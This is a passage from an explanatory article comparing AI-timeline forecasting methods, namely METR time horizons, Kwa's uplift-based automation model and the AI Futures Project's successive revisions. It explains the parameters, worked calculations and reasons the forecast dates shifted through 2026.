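METR's record had little influence on the choice. Kokotajlo considered whether the faster growth since 2024 supported a lower $d$ but leaned against it, for two reasons given by the AI Futures Project. First, progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, where there is no theoretical reason to expect super-exponential growth. Second, the faster growth could be a temporary effect of reinforcement learning. He still thought it plausible, though unlikely, that it was the start of a climb to infinity.

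One commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* objected to using the infinite-horizon argument to predict when the automated coder will arrive, because the argument is about how capability converts into METR's time horizons. If each gain in capability adds more to the horizon at the high end, an AI will reach a three-year horizon with less effective compute, but that won't make it any better at replacing programmers. Lifland replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI could do the job.

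Lifland's reply works if a given horizon implies the same coding ability whichever curve led to it. Kokotajlo wasn't sure of this. He noted that switching to an exponential would change how he interpreted horizon lengths, and so possibly the horizon an automated coder needs. In the worked example, an exponential reaches a required horizon of one month in 26 months, sooner than a curve with $d = 0.92$ reaches a required horizon of one year. Tests that change $d$ but not the required horizon may therefore exaggerate how much the dates depend on the curve.

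Another commenter doubted that effective compute belongs on the horizontal axis. Semiconductor progress up to 2010 followed a straight line slightly more closely when plotted against years than against cumulative investment. A forecaster in 1990 who adjusted for expected investment might have done worse than one who extended the trend over years. But a reply cited a 2013 comparison of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. Production usually grows exponentially, so it is hard to tell which of the two is the better predictor until its growth rate changes. AI forecasters have the same difficulty, because computing power has grown fairly steadily throughout METR's record.

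### A model without the time horizon

Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined to determine $d$. In February 2026 he published a simpler model through METR, with 8 parameters and no time horizon. It took him about 15 hours to build and write up. The model tracks $f$, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\mu} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \frac{1}{1 + \left(E_{1/2}/CS\right)^{v}}$$

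Here $S$ is software efficiency, $L$ is the number of human researchers, $C$ is computing power and $\beta$ is research difficulty. The exponents $\mu$ and $\zeta$ set the returns to labour and computing power. $E_{1/2}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly the share rises from there.

People work only on the tasks AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, twice as many people are available for each of the rest, so effective research labour doubles. This multiplier is called the uplift and equals $1/(1-f)$, where $f$ is the fraction of tasks AI does. Kwa estimated that it was between 1.33 and 2 in January 2026, which means AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks.

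A rough calculation shows where the forecast comes from. Suppose $f$ starts at 37.5%, so the ratio of automated to remaining work is 0.6. At 99% automation the ratio is 99, which is 165 times higher. If $v$ is $1/3$, which is within Kwa's range, the ratio grows as the cube root of effective compute, so a 165-fold rise requires about 4.5 million times as much effective compute. Kwa assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate the increase takes six years, until the start of 2032. His full simulation, in which automation speeds up research while growth in computing power eventually slows, gives a median of 2032 for 99% automation.

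Kwa deliberately left out super-exponential growth in capability. His forecast is still earlier than most of the automated-coder dates at $d = 1$ in the table, though it is for a different milestone, 99% automation of research. Forecasts without super-exponential growth therefore need not be as late as the 2040s, because those late dates also depend on requiring a very long horizon.

In the simpler model, slower automation and a higher $\beta$ delay the forecast most, but the median moves past 2036 only when both are combined. Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses. These two parameters are as hard to measure as $d$, but they produce a narrower range of dates.

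### Whether uplift is easier to pin down

Kwa argued that even rough estimates of uplift could give much tighter forecasts than time horizons do. In his research note, he thought a test on pre-2026 data was probably not feasible, because AI did very little of the research before 2025. In the discussion that followed, he suggested a more limited test of whether a forecasting model could reproduce the change in uplift between the start of 2025 and the start of 2026.

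Kwa took the uplift in 2026 to be 1.6, or 37.5% automation, and assumed that AI could do at most 20% of the work a year earlier. The ratio of automated to remaining work would then have risen from 0.25 to 0.6. He calculated that AI would reach 95% automation of research at a horizon of about 14 years, compared with Lifland's 125, and before about 2045. He concluded that forecasters should give less weight to the late dates that come from $d = 1$.

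One AI Futures author doubted that uplift would narrow the forecasts much, because there was very little evidence about its current level and none that automation follows the S-shaped curve Kwa assumed. The author later agreed with Kwa that uplift could plausibly become the better measure by the end of 2026.

The doubt was reasonable at the time. If automation was 20% at the start of 2025 and the ratio of automated to unautomated work grows by the same factor each year, an uplift of 1.6 in January 2026 implies 95% automation about four years after that date. An uplift of 2 implies two years, and an uplift of 1.33 implies 14 years. All three uplifts are within Kwa's range for January 2026.

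Uplift is also hard to measure. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers in its experiments held back some of their work because they expected AI to speed it up, and many now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task less informative. METR's estimates of uplift ranged from 1.04 to 1.2, far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's employees reported, though METR thought its figures were too low.

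In August 2026 the authors nevertheless gave uplift more weight than time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that people disagree strongly about how super-exponential the horizon trend is, which can lead to vastly different predictions. Kokotajlo had also worried that METR might stop measuring horizons by 2027 because longer tasks cost so much to build. Without those measurements, forecasters might be unable to tell steady growth from a climb to infinity.

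The new method extends the trend in uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The table shows how many months this takes from other starting points, and how much that number changes if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

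| Current uplift | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | 10% less time each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | 30 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 21 | 18 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 13 | 12 |

With Kokotajlo's central estimate, the acceleration changes the date by only three months. About four doublings of uplift remain, compared with 10 to 17 for the time horizon, so the shrinking of doubling times has less time to build up. A forecast based on uplift therefore depends less on the exponent, but that doesn't mean anyone has measured the exponent of the uplift trend.

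The level and the doubling time matter more, and both are uncertain. Anthropic's employee surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. This estimate was lengthened to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Two survey results are enough to estimate a doubling time, but not whether it is changing.

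### What moved the forecasts

The AI Futures Project's published explanations show how much of each revision came from new measurements. The first revision changed the model. With Lifland's median parameters, AI 2027's super-exponential forecast put the arrival of a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model put it in December 2031. The project breaks down this delay of about five years as follows.

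| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before full coding automation | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting experimental computing power as an input | 1 year |
| Updated parameters, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of this change came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected. The modelers acknowledge that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did.

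The next revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates earlier instead. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Data played a larger part than in the previous revision. The trend was steeper on METR's new January 2026 task suite, and newer models had continued the fast growth. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

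In the worked example, with $d = 0.92$ and a three-year requirement, shortening the first doubling from 5.5 months to 4 moves the date about 12 months earlier, and lowering the requirement to one year moves it another three months earlier. This suggests that most of Kokotajlo's revision came from a new estimate of the slope. A change in $d$ was not among the reasons given for the revision.

The forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and AI company revenue all gave nearly the same date for the automated coder. But the same people chose the parameters for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried to choose the values before looking at the results.

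The authors also raised their estimate of how fast events were moving, from about 65% of the pace in AI 2027 to between 70% and 90%. They had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, so the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing.

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The original scenario was also named for that year. The December 2025 model had moved the forecasts away from 2027, and the April and August updates had moved them back towards it.

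Kokotajlo and Lifland had seen the same measurements, but their median dates for the automated coder were two years apart in April, about the same gap as in December. In August, a reader pointed out that their forecasts for AI at the level of top experts weren't converging either, and one of them replied that this was "increasingly causing me angst."
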